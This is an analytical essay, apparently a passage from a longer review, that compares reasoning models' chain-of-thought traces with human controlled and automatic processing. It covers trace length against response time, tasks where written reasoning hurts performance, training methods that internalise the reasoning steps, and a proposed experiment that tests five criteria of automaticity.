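If a chain of thought resembles controlled processing, a model should write longer traces on problems that take people longer, and written reasoning should make it worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse. A model could fail either test, since the way it generates text doesn't force it to write more about harder problems.

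### Trace length and response time

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made the main comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational reasoning (such as working out who is tallest from a set of comparisons), intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' traces, because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

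In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's trace length had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response time within a task, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most, for both people and models.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on seven points, one for each task. The tasks also differ in how much there is to read and describe. A coloured grid takes longer to read than a sum, and a model needs more tokens to describe it, however hard the reasoning is. The correlation within tasks is better evidence, but it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 in Hu and Wang's own tests of two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks.

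A correlation also doesn't measure the overall amount of effort. DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces about two kinds of sentences that people find hard. Garden-path sentences, such as "while the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", lead readers to a wrong interpretation before the end. Comparative illusions, such as "more people have been to Russia than I have", sound fine but make no sense. DeepSeek-R1 still uses about 1,000 tokens or more on control sentences, though people understand these with almost no effort.

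Hu and Wang describe a similar objection by Vankov and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for 2 + 2. Vankov's team also found that changing the model's reasoning-effort setting had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They suggested that trace length may reflect learned verbosity. De Varda's team replied that traces do get longer as problems get more complex, starting from a minimum length that even trivial problems reach.

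Hu and Wang varied the same setting and found that the correlations with human response time hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the match is a stable result of training. However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces, especially in arithmetic, so one would expect little change in the correlations. Hu and Wang note that stable correlations would be uninformative if the manipulation failed.

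### Different attempts at the same problem

People and models may respond to difficulty differently even if they agree on which problems are hard. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda's data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On the ARC puzzles, trace length correlated only weakly with human response time, between 0.16 and 0.30 in five reasoning models. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. The pattern was the same on the intuitive problems, though the difference in human times was not statistically significant.

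People seem to have given up in many of the cases where they failed. Among wrong answers, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of changes halved the link between time and success. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt than their successful ones, even after Wang adjusted for length.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle. The analysis adjusts for some models being wordier in general, but it can't show that any one model writes more when it fails. The results for relational reasoning are less clear, because each model made only five to eight errors and the link between length and success changed direction depending on whether Wang analysed the models separately or together with people.

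DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong. Some of the extra length may therefore come from a model losing track of the problem rather than from a deliberate increase in effort.

### Steps, imitation or a shared limit

Trace length could match human response time simply because some problems need more steps. Any system that adds numbers one at a time, for example, will take longer to add three than to add two. The match would then reflect the problems and would not be evidence of a limit that people and models share.

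Hu and Wang's arithmetic results partly address this. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, sums without and with a carry, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. Models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The effort setting hardly affected the traces, however, so these are closer to 16 comparisons made three times each. Most of the results also fit the simple explanation, since a carry or an extra number adds a step.

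Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in numerals, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern. Carrying adds the same step in either format, so the number of steps alone would not predict a difference. But a significant effect in one format and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the two effects differ, and Hu and Wang report no direct test of the difference.

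Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid the problem by using abductive reasoning, in which a person looks for the best explanation of some facts. The difficulty of such a task can't be determined from its formal structure. Arthur still found that human and model effort matched, and that people and models tended to make similar errors. The match improved when the models could explore several lines of reasoning. These findings make it less likely that the models were responding to some obvious feature of the task, but harder cases may still have more explanations to consider, and considering each one takes additional steps.

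The match could also come from imitation. Models learn from text in which people write more about problems they find difficult, so a model might write longer traces for those problems without needing the extra length. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 14 models, including six "distilled" models trained to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1.

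| Models | Average correlation with human response time |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Instruction-tuned models before distillation | 0.53 |
| The same models after distillation | 0.34 |

After training to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long traces, the distilled models matched human effort less closely than before, which suggests that imitation alone does not produce the match seen in DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning and not from passive imitation.

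The table supports only part of this conclusion. The instruction-tuned models already reached 0.53 without reinforcement learning on long traces, so most of the match was present before that training. The match could have come from human text, or from writing out the steps each problem needs. The experiment shows that copying another model's traces damages the match, but not whether learning from human writing creates it.

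Hu and colleagues explain the damage by a fixed multiplier: the distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the original models. But a fixed multiplier can't lower these correlations, which use the logarithm of trace length:

log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log(length)

Multiplying every trace length by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Distillation must therefore have changed which problems received the longer traces.

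### When deliberation makes people worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people perform worse, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first.

| Task | Why deliberation may hurt people | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an artificial grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Large losses in most models |
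| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | Losses in all six models |
| Learning categories with exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | Learning took two to four times as long |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining how both statements could be true makes them seem compatible | Large gains in some models, small losses in others |
| Judging the tilt of a glass of water | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
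| Choosing the best apartment | There is too much to keep in mind | Mostly gains |

In the grammar task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. Suppose every string starts with M, continues with any number of Vs, and ends in either R or XT. Then MVR, MR and MVVXT are grammatical, but MVXR is not. People who have seen examples can often tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones without being able to state the rules. Someone who tries to state them might settle for "starts with M and may contain an X", and so wrongly accept MVXR. Someone relying on an overall sense of which letters go together could reject it, because R never follows X in the examples.

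Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and tested models on 44 strings for each, half of them grammatical, so guessing would give 50%. The models saw 15 examples before each test string. The ungrammatical strings differed from grammatical ones by a single letter, so a rough rule would often miss the change. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse.

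The largest reported drop, 36.3 percentage points, is less reliable because it compares two different models on the same 440 problems: o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the study, and GPT-4o answering directly. The researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the drop also reflects the effects of any other differences between the models.

For the face task, the researchers generated images of people who shared the same age group, hair colour, eye colour and other described features, so that a description using those features could not single out the right face. The model saw one person and had to find them among five candidates. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only slightly, from 97.8% to 94.8%, and one of the weaker models showed no significant loss.

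In the category task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group for eight vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first, out of a maximum of 15. With reasoning, its accuracy settled at about 80%, as expected if it kept sorting by that one feature and getting the two exceptions wrong.

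The correct answers were in the context throughout, so the model did not lack memory. When the researchers explicitly told it to match licence plates, reasoning no longer slowed it down. The slowdown therefore came from the strategy the model adopted when it reasoned, which an instruction could change.

### Why a human limit may not carry over

Liu and colleagues expected the other three tasks to work differently because people and models have different abilities. In the inconsistency task, the psychologists had recruited people without training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal about it. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done better than GPT-4o when answering directly, lost a few points.

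In the glass-of-water task, people can draw on their experience of tilting things. Models probably have no such experience, so verbal reasoning can't disrupt their use of it. They chose the right water level only about 40% of the time, with or without verbal reasoning.

The apartment task is the most relevant to limited capacity. Human participants saw each of 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds, and chose better after being distracted than after deliberating. The models were given more than six times as many statements, but could reread all of them. When one apartment was clearly best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

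The losses that people and models share therefore seem to come from the weaknesses of language and simple rules, rather than from limited capacity. The one task that overloads human working memory mostly gave the opposite result in models. The researchers acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may also have removed some of the human effects.

They also tested whether knowing where deliberation makes people worse helps to find tasks where written reasoning makes models worse. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning, and no sample had an average drop in performance as large as theirs. But their 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are not 50 independent successes for the method. The models date from 2024, and newer reasoning models may have learned to avoid some of these mistakes.

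Any text between the examples and the answer might worsen a model's performance, regardless of its content. Replacing the reasoning with filler dots, like those used to test serial order, would show whether the content of the reasoning causes the losses.

### Holding the number of steps fixed

To test for a shared limit, an experiment would have to make a problem harder for people without adding steps. One way is to change only the names in a relational problem:

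| Distinct names | Similar names |
|---|---|
| Bab is older than Kel | Bab is older than Bap |
| Kel is older than Tiv | Bap is older than Bav |
| Is Bab older than Tiv? | Is Bab older than Bav? |

Both versions need the same deduction, but people have more trouble remembering the order of words that sound alike. Real problems would have more premises, all the names would have the same number of tokens, and people would solve the same problems to confirm that similar names slowed them down. The measure would be:

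extra effort = log(effort with similar names) − log(effort with distinct names)

Effort is measured by response time in people and by trace length in models. Extra effort is the increase in the natural logarithm of either measure, so going from 20 seconds to 25 and going from 400 tokens to 500 both count as 0.22. A separate condition with added premises would show how strongly each model's trace length changes with the number of steps.

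Even if similar names led to longer traces, the model might only be imitating, having learned to express doubt when names look confusing. The experimenters would therefore repeat the test, deleting any sentence that rechecked or doubted an earlier one as soon as the model wrote it, then letting the model continue.

| Similar names lengthen the trace | Deleting the checks lowers accuracy more with similar names | Most likely reading |
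|---|---|---|
| No | No | Trace length follows the number of steps |
| Yes | No | The model imitates hesitation that it does not need |
| Yes | Yes | Similar names interfere with the model's reasoning, and it uses the extra text to compensate |

The third row would be the best evidence for a shared limit, but the names are also spelled alike, so a model might confuse the spellings where people confuse the sounds. Each model would attempt every problem many times. The experimenters could then also compare its successful traces with its failed ones, which Wang's data did not allow.

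## Practice: training a model to do without the written steps

A child works out 4 + 3 by counting, while an adult knows the answer. In people, long practice under consistent rules can make a controlled process automatic, as it did in Shiffrin and Schneider's visual search experiments. Similarly, training can teach a language model to answer without the written steps it once used. If those steps were controlled processing, the other features of controlled processing should disappear along with them.

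### Strengthening and stored answers

Psychologists have two main accounts of how practice makes a task automatic for people. In the first, which includes Shiffrin and Schneider's theory, practice strengthens the process a person already uses. Each consistent trial strengthens the link between a stimulus and its response, so the process needs less and less attention.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that with practice people switch from working out answers to remembering them. A beginner uses a general method, such as counting, and stores a separate memory of the problem and its solution each time. When a problem comes up again, the method and the retrieval of each memory start together, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. More memories make it more likely that one will be retrieved quickly, so retrieval finishes first more often, until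 the person stops using the method.

Both accounts have to explain the power law of practice, which describes how people speed up on nearly every task:

response time = *a* + *b* × *N*⁻ᶜ

*N* is the number of practice trials, *a* is the fastest time the person can reach, *b* is the time that practice can save, and *c* is the rate of learning. If *a* is 400 milliseconds, *b* is 1,000 and *c* is 0.5, the person takes 1,400 milliseconds on the first trial, 900 on the fourth, 650 on the 16th and 500 on the 100th. Practice up to the fourth trial saves 500 milliseconds, and all later practice can save only 500 more.

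A stronger process should help with any new problem of the same kind, whereas stored answers help only with the problems a person has practised. In 1997, the psychologist Timothy Rickard tested people on invented arithmetic. They had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem, and what they learned was highly specific to those problems. Both findings support the stored-answer account. But the power law held only within each strategy, not for the data as a whole, which counts against Logan's version of the theory.

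Logan's theory also explains why several features might change at once. Load slows people down because they have difficulty using their initial method, so its effect should fade when they stop using that method. However, Logan doubted that all initial methods share one set of features.

### Removing the steps gradually

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained models to answer without written steps, and compared this to people who know a subject so well that they go straight to the conclusion. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They trained a model to write every step of a multiplication, then gradually deleted the steps from the training examples, starting with the first.

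For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model reads and writes all numbers backwards, with the units first:

| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

In the experiments, the researchers removed eight more tokens after each pass through the training data. The steps for two nine-digit numbers took 246 tokens, so removing them all took about 31 passes. The main model was GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

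| Digits in each number | Trained without steps | Writes all steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model without steps was also 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them.

The method was fragile. Training failed when the researchers removed 16 tokens per round instead of eight. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one learned the task and the other did not. With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the written steps, but with the rest removed it got over 70% right at four times the usual speed.

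The model had learned a procedure that worked on new problems. It can't have been recalling whole answers, because the training data contained about 808,000 examples, or 1% of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. For nine-digit numbers, the share is practically zero. The result is therefore closer to a strengthened process than to Logan's stored answers.

School word problems were harder to internalise. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% with written steps, 38% when trained without them and 51% after gradual removal. Gradual removal recovered 13 of the 30 percentage points lost by training without the steps. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gradual removal recovered only 3 of 46 points.

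### What replaces the written steps

A model that no longer writes its steps might carry out the same steps internally or use a different procedure. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication as the written steps were gradually removed from its training. It got every problem right, while models trained without written steps got less than 1% right, even with 12 layers.

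The model had reorganised the calculation. In the first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits, one from each number, and the model stored information about their products at different positions in the text. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, there are four products:

| Place in the answer | Products | Total with carry | Digit written |
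|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6 | 10 | 0, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 |

The products don't depend on one another, so the model can compute them all at once. Only the carries need to be done in order. Bai and colleagues describe the model as caching and retrieving the products, but this is not retrieval in Logan's sense, because the stored values come from the current problem, not earlier ones.

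Bai and colleagues also trained a model that never saw written steps but had to predict the running total for each digit from its own activations. It too reached perfect accuracy, so the written steps may help mainly by showing the network which intermediate values to compute.

Multiplication may also be a special case. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because the digits are in a single line. When the digits' products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters can do the task. If the paper is right, gradually removing the written steps may have helped the model handle an awkward layout, which is not much like a person's skill becoming automatic.

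A theoretical result suggests that the method also works beyond multiplication. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. They proved that a transformer can learn to compute it through gradual removal of the written steps in log₂ *k* stages, where *k* is the number of relevant bits, so the number of stages grows as slowly as the rounds of merging did in the card problem. The network in the proof also has log₂ *k* layers, so depth again limits how many dependent steps it can carry out internally. In the experiments, the steps moved into deeper and deeper layers.

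Other methods replace the written steps with latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes a version that replaces one stage of the reasoning at a time. A model trained this way still has extra forward passes and a place to store results, so it is a weaker test of automatic processing than a model that answers immediately. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, found that methods without written steps are often less accurate than written reasoning, although *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes one that has narrowed the gap.

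### Distilling the answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed all the steps at once. System 2 and System 1 are popular names for controlled and automatic thinking. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using intermediate text, kept the answers that were consistent across repeated attempts, and trained the same model to give those answers directly.

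| Intermediate text | Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase the question | Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Rewrite the prompt without opinions | Answer trivia despite a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
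| Judge several qualities separately | Agree with people about which of two responses is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Reason step by step | Solve school word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers to the first task, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. Much of the gain on that task therefore came from practising on answers that were more likely to be right, rather than from absorbing the intermediate text.

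Yu and colleagues compare the failure on word problems to people's inability to do some tasks without deliberate thought. But Deng and colleagues had some success with the same set of problems, so the failure may come from the training. Yu's team removed the steps all at once, used about 7,500 training examples compared with Deng's 378,000, and trained on answers of which only 57% were correct. The two teams also used different models, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

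### Whether the other criteria change too

Most tests of the individual criteria use different models and tasks, so they cannot show whether the criteria describe a single kind of processing. Training a model to do without the written steps provides a stronger test because the model and task stay the same and only the amount of practice changes. If the criteria do describe a single kind of processing, the model should become less sensitive to load, harder to interrupt and less responsive to new instructions, all at the same time. If they are separate features, as Moors argues, some could change without the others.

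The experiments so far leave most of this open. Deng and colleagues report only accuracy and speed. Accuracy stayed high from four digits to nine, but they trained a separate model for each length, so this doesn't show how a single model performs under a heavier load. Bai and colleagues' results are relevant to serial order because their model did much of the calculation in parallel. These two studies and Yu's don't report what happens when a model has to retain other information at the same time or is interrupted.

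The coin task comes closest to testing sensitivity to instructions. Adding "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes-or-no answer raised the original model's accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, while the distilled model did about equally well however Yu and colleagues worded the prompt. But the added words only clarified the same task, and a model that already understands a task doesn't need the clarification, so this difference isn't good evidence that the distilled model is less sensitive to instructions. A proper test would use instructions that change what the model has to do.

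Two papers describe reasoning without written steps as hard to control. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that such reasoning has no built-in way to be guided or corrected, and *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it "largely uncontrolled". Both statements describe how the models work and are not results of a test that a model could have passed.

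### The trace as a habit

So far, the comparison has assumed that the written trace is the controlled process and the direct answer is the automatic one. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It models people as language models that complete patterns learned from their culture. On this view, deliberation is a longer completion than a quick judgement, and is itself a learned habit that people use when several responses compete.

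The theory explains the effect of load without assuming a separate controlled system. Someone rehearsing digits has to keep bringing them back to mind, which interrupts any long chain of thought. A short, well-practised response finishes before the rehearsal can interrupt it. Repetition can also make a series of steps automatic, even when the steps are logical. For example, someone who has often reasoned from "if it's raining, the ground is wet" and "it's raining" to "the ground is wet" will eventually do so without effort. Leibo and colleagues add that argument has little effect on such habits, which change mainly through further repetition.

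If the same is true of language models, a reasoning model's trace may already be a habit before anyone removes a step, because reinforcement learning has repeatedly rewarded that way of writing. The trace's length would then not be evidence of controlled processing.

People can control a procedure they have learned through repetition. Pupils who have practised long division until the order of the steps is a habit can still stop halfway, correct a number they misread, or decide that an estimate is enough. Similarly, Logan notes that adults who know their sums by heart can still add by counting. A model also learns to write traces through repetition, but whether the traces are automatic depends on whether the model can still stop, correct or replace the procedure.

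### Testing all five criteria together

One experiment could address both questions. It would use copies of a single open model and a version of the card problem from the tests of serial order. In this version, a symbol would replace each instruction. For example, K might mean "swap the first two cards" and M "move the first card to the end". The sequence K M K would turn A B C D E into C A D E B.

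Every prompt would include a key to six symbols. The key would stay the same for half of the copies of the model (consistent mapping) and give the symbols new meanings in every problem for the other half (varied mapping). All the copies would first learn to write the new row after each symbol. The experimenters would then gradually remove these steps for half of each group and train the rest for the same amount with the steps kept.

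Eight-symbol lists allow about 200 million possible problems, so nearly all the test problems would be new. A few problems would appear repeatedly during training. If a copy improved only on those, it would be storing answers, as Logan's theory predicts.

The experimenters would test each copy before the removal began and after every stage:

| Criterion | Test | Sign of automatic processing |
|---|---|---|
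| Dependence on working memory | Keep unrelated words in mind while solving the problem | The words do less harm |
| Limited capacity | Track one row of cards or four, in prompts of equal length | Extra rows do less harm, after allowing for independent mistakes |
| Serial order | Replace an intermediate row with another | The answer follows the replacement less often |
| Interruptibility | Insert a stop word during a series of problems | The copy answers more problems after the stop word |
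| Sensitivity to instructions | Swap the meanings of K and M in the key | More answers fit the old key |

A copy that writes no steps can't receive a signal in the middle of a problem, so the stop word would come between problems for every copy, and the experimenters would count extra problems instead of extra tokens. The swapped key would give clear results, because it changes the correct answer for K M K from C A D E B to B D E A C, and a copy that still used the old meanings would give the old answer.

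Serial order would be the hardest to measure, because without the written rows the experimenters would have to find the intermediate row in the model's activations and change it there. A change with no effect would count as evidence only if the method had passed a positive control.

The four hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Copies to examine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria belong together | Fixed key, steps removed | All five measures shift towards automatic processing |
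| The criteria are separate | Fixed key, steps removed | Some measures shift and others stay the same |
| The trace is an automatic habit | Fixed key, steps kept | The copies keep to the old key and continue after the stop word |
| The trace is a learned procedure under control | Fixed key, steps kept | The copies follow the new key and stop when told to |

The copies trained with changing keys would be the comparison. Further training can make a model worse at following any instruction, which would look like automatic processing on the last two tests. If the copies with changing keys also got worse at stopping, the cause would be training in general, not consistent practice. If they also became less sensitive to load after losing their written steps, then removing the steps would be enough to reduce that sensitivity, and consistency would matter less in models than in people.

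The experimenters would need several copies of the model in each group, since Deng and colleagues' training sometimes failed by chance. If load stopped mattering early in the removal of the written steps and the old key took hold only at the end, the load test might just be more sensitive, so the difference in timing wouldn't establish that the two criteria are separate. A measure that still hadn't shifted by the end of training would be better evidence of that, provided the test could detect a change.
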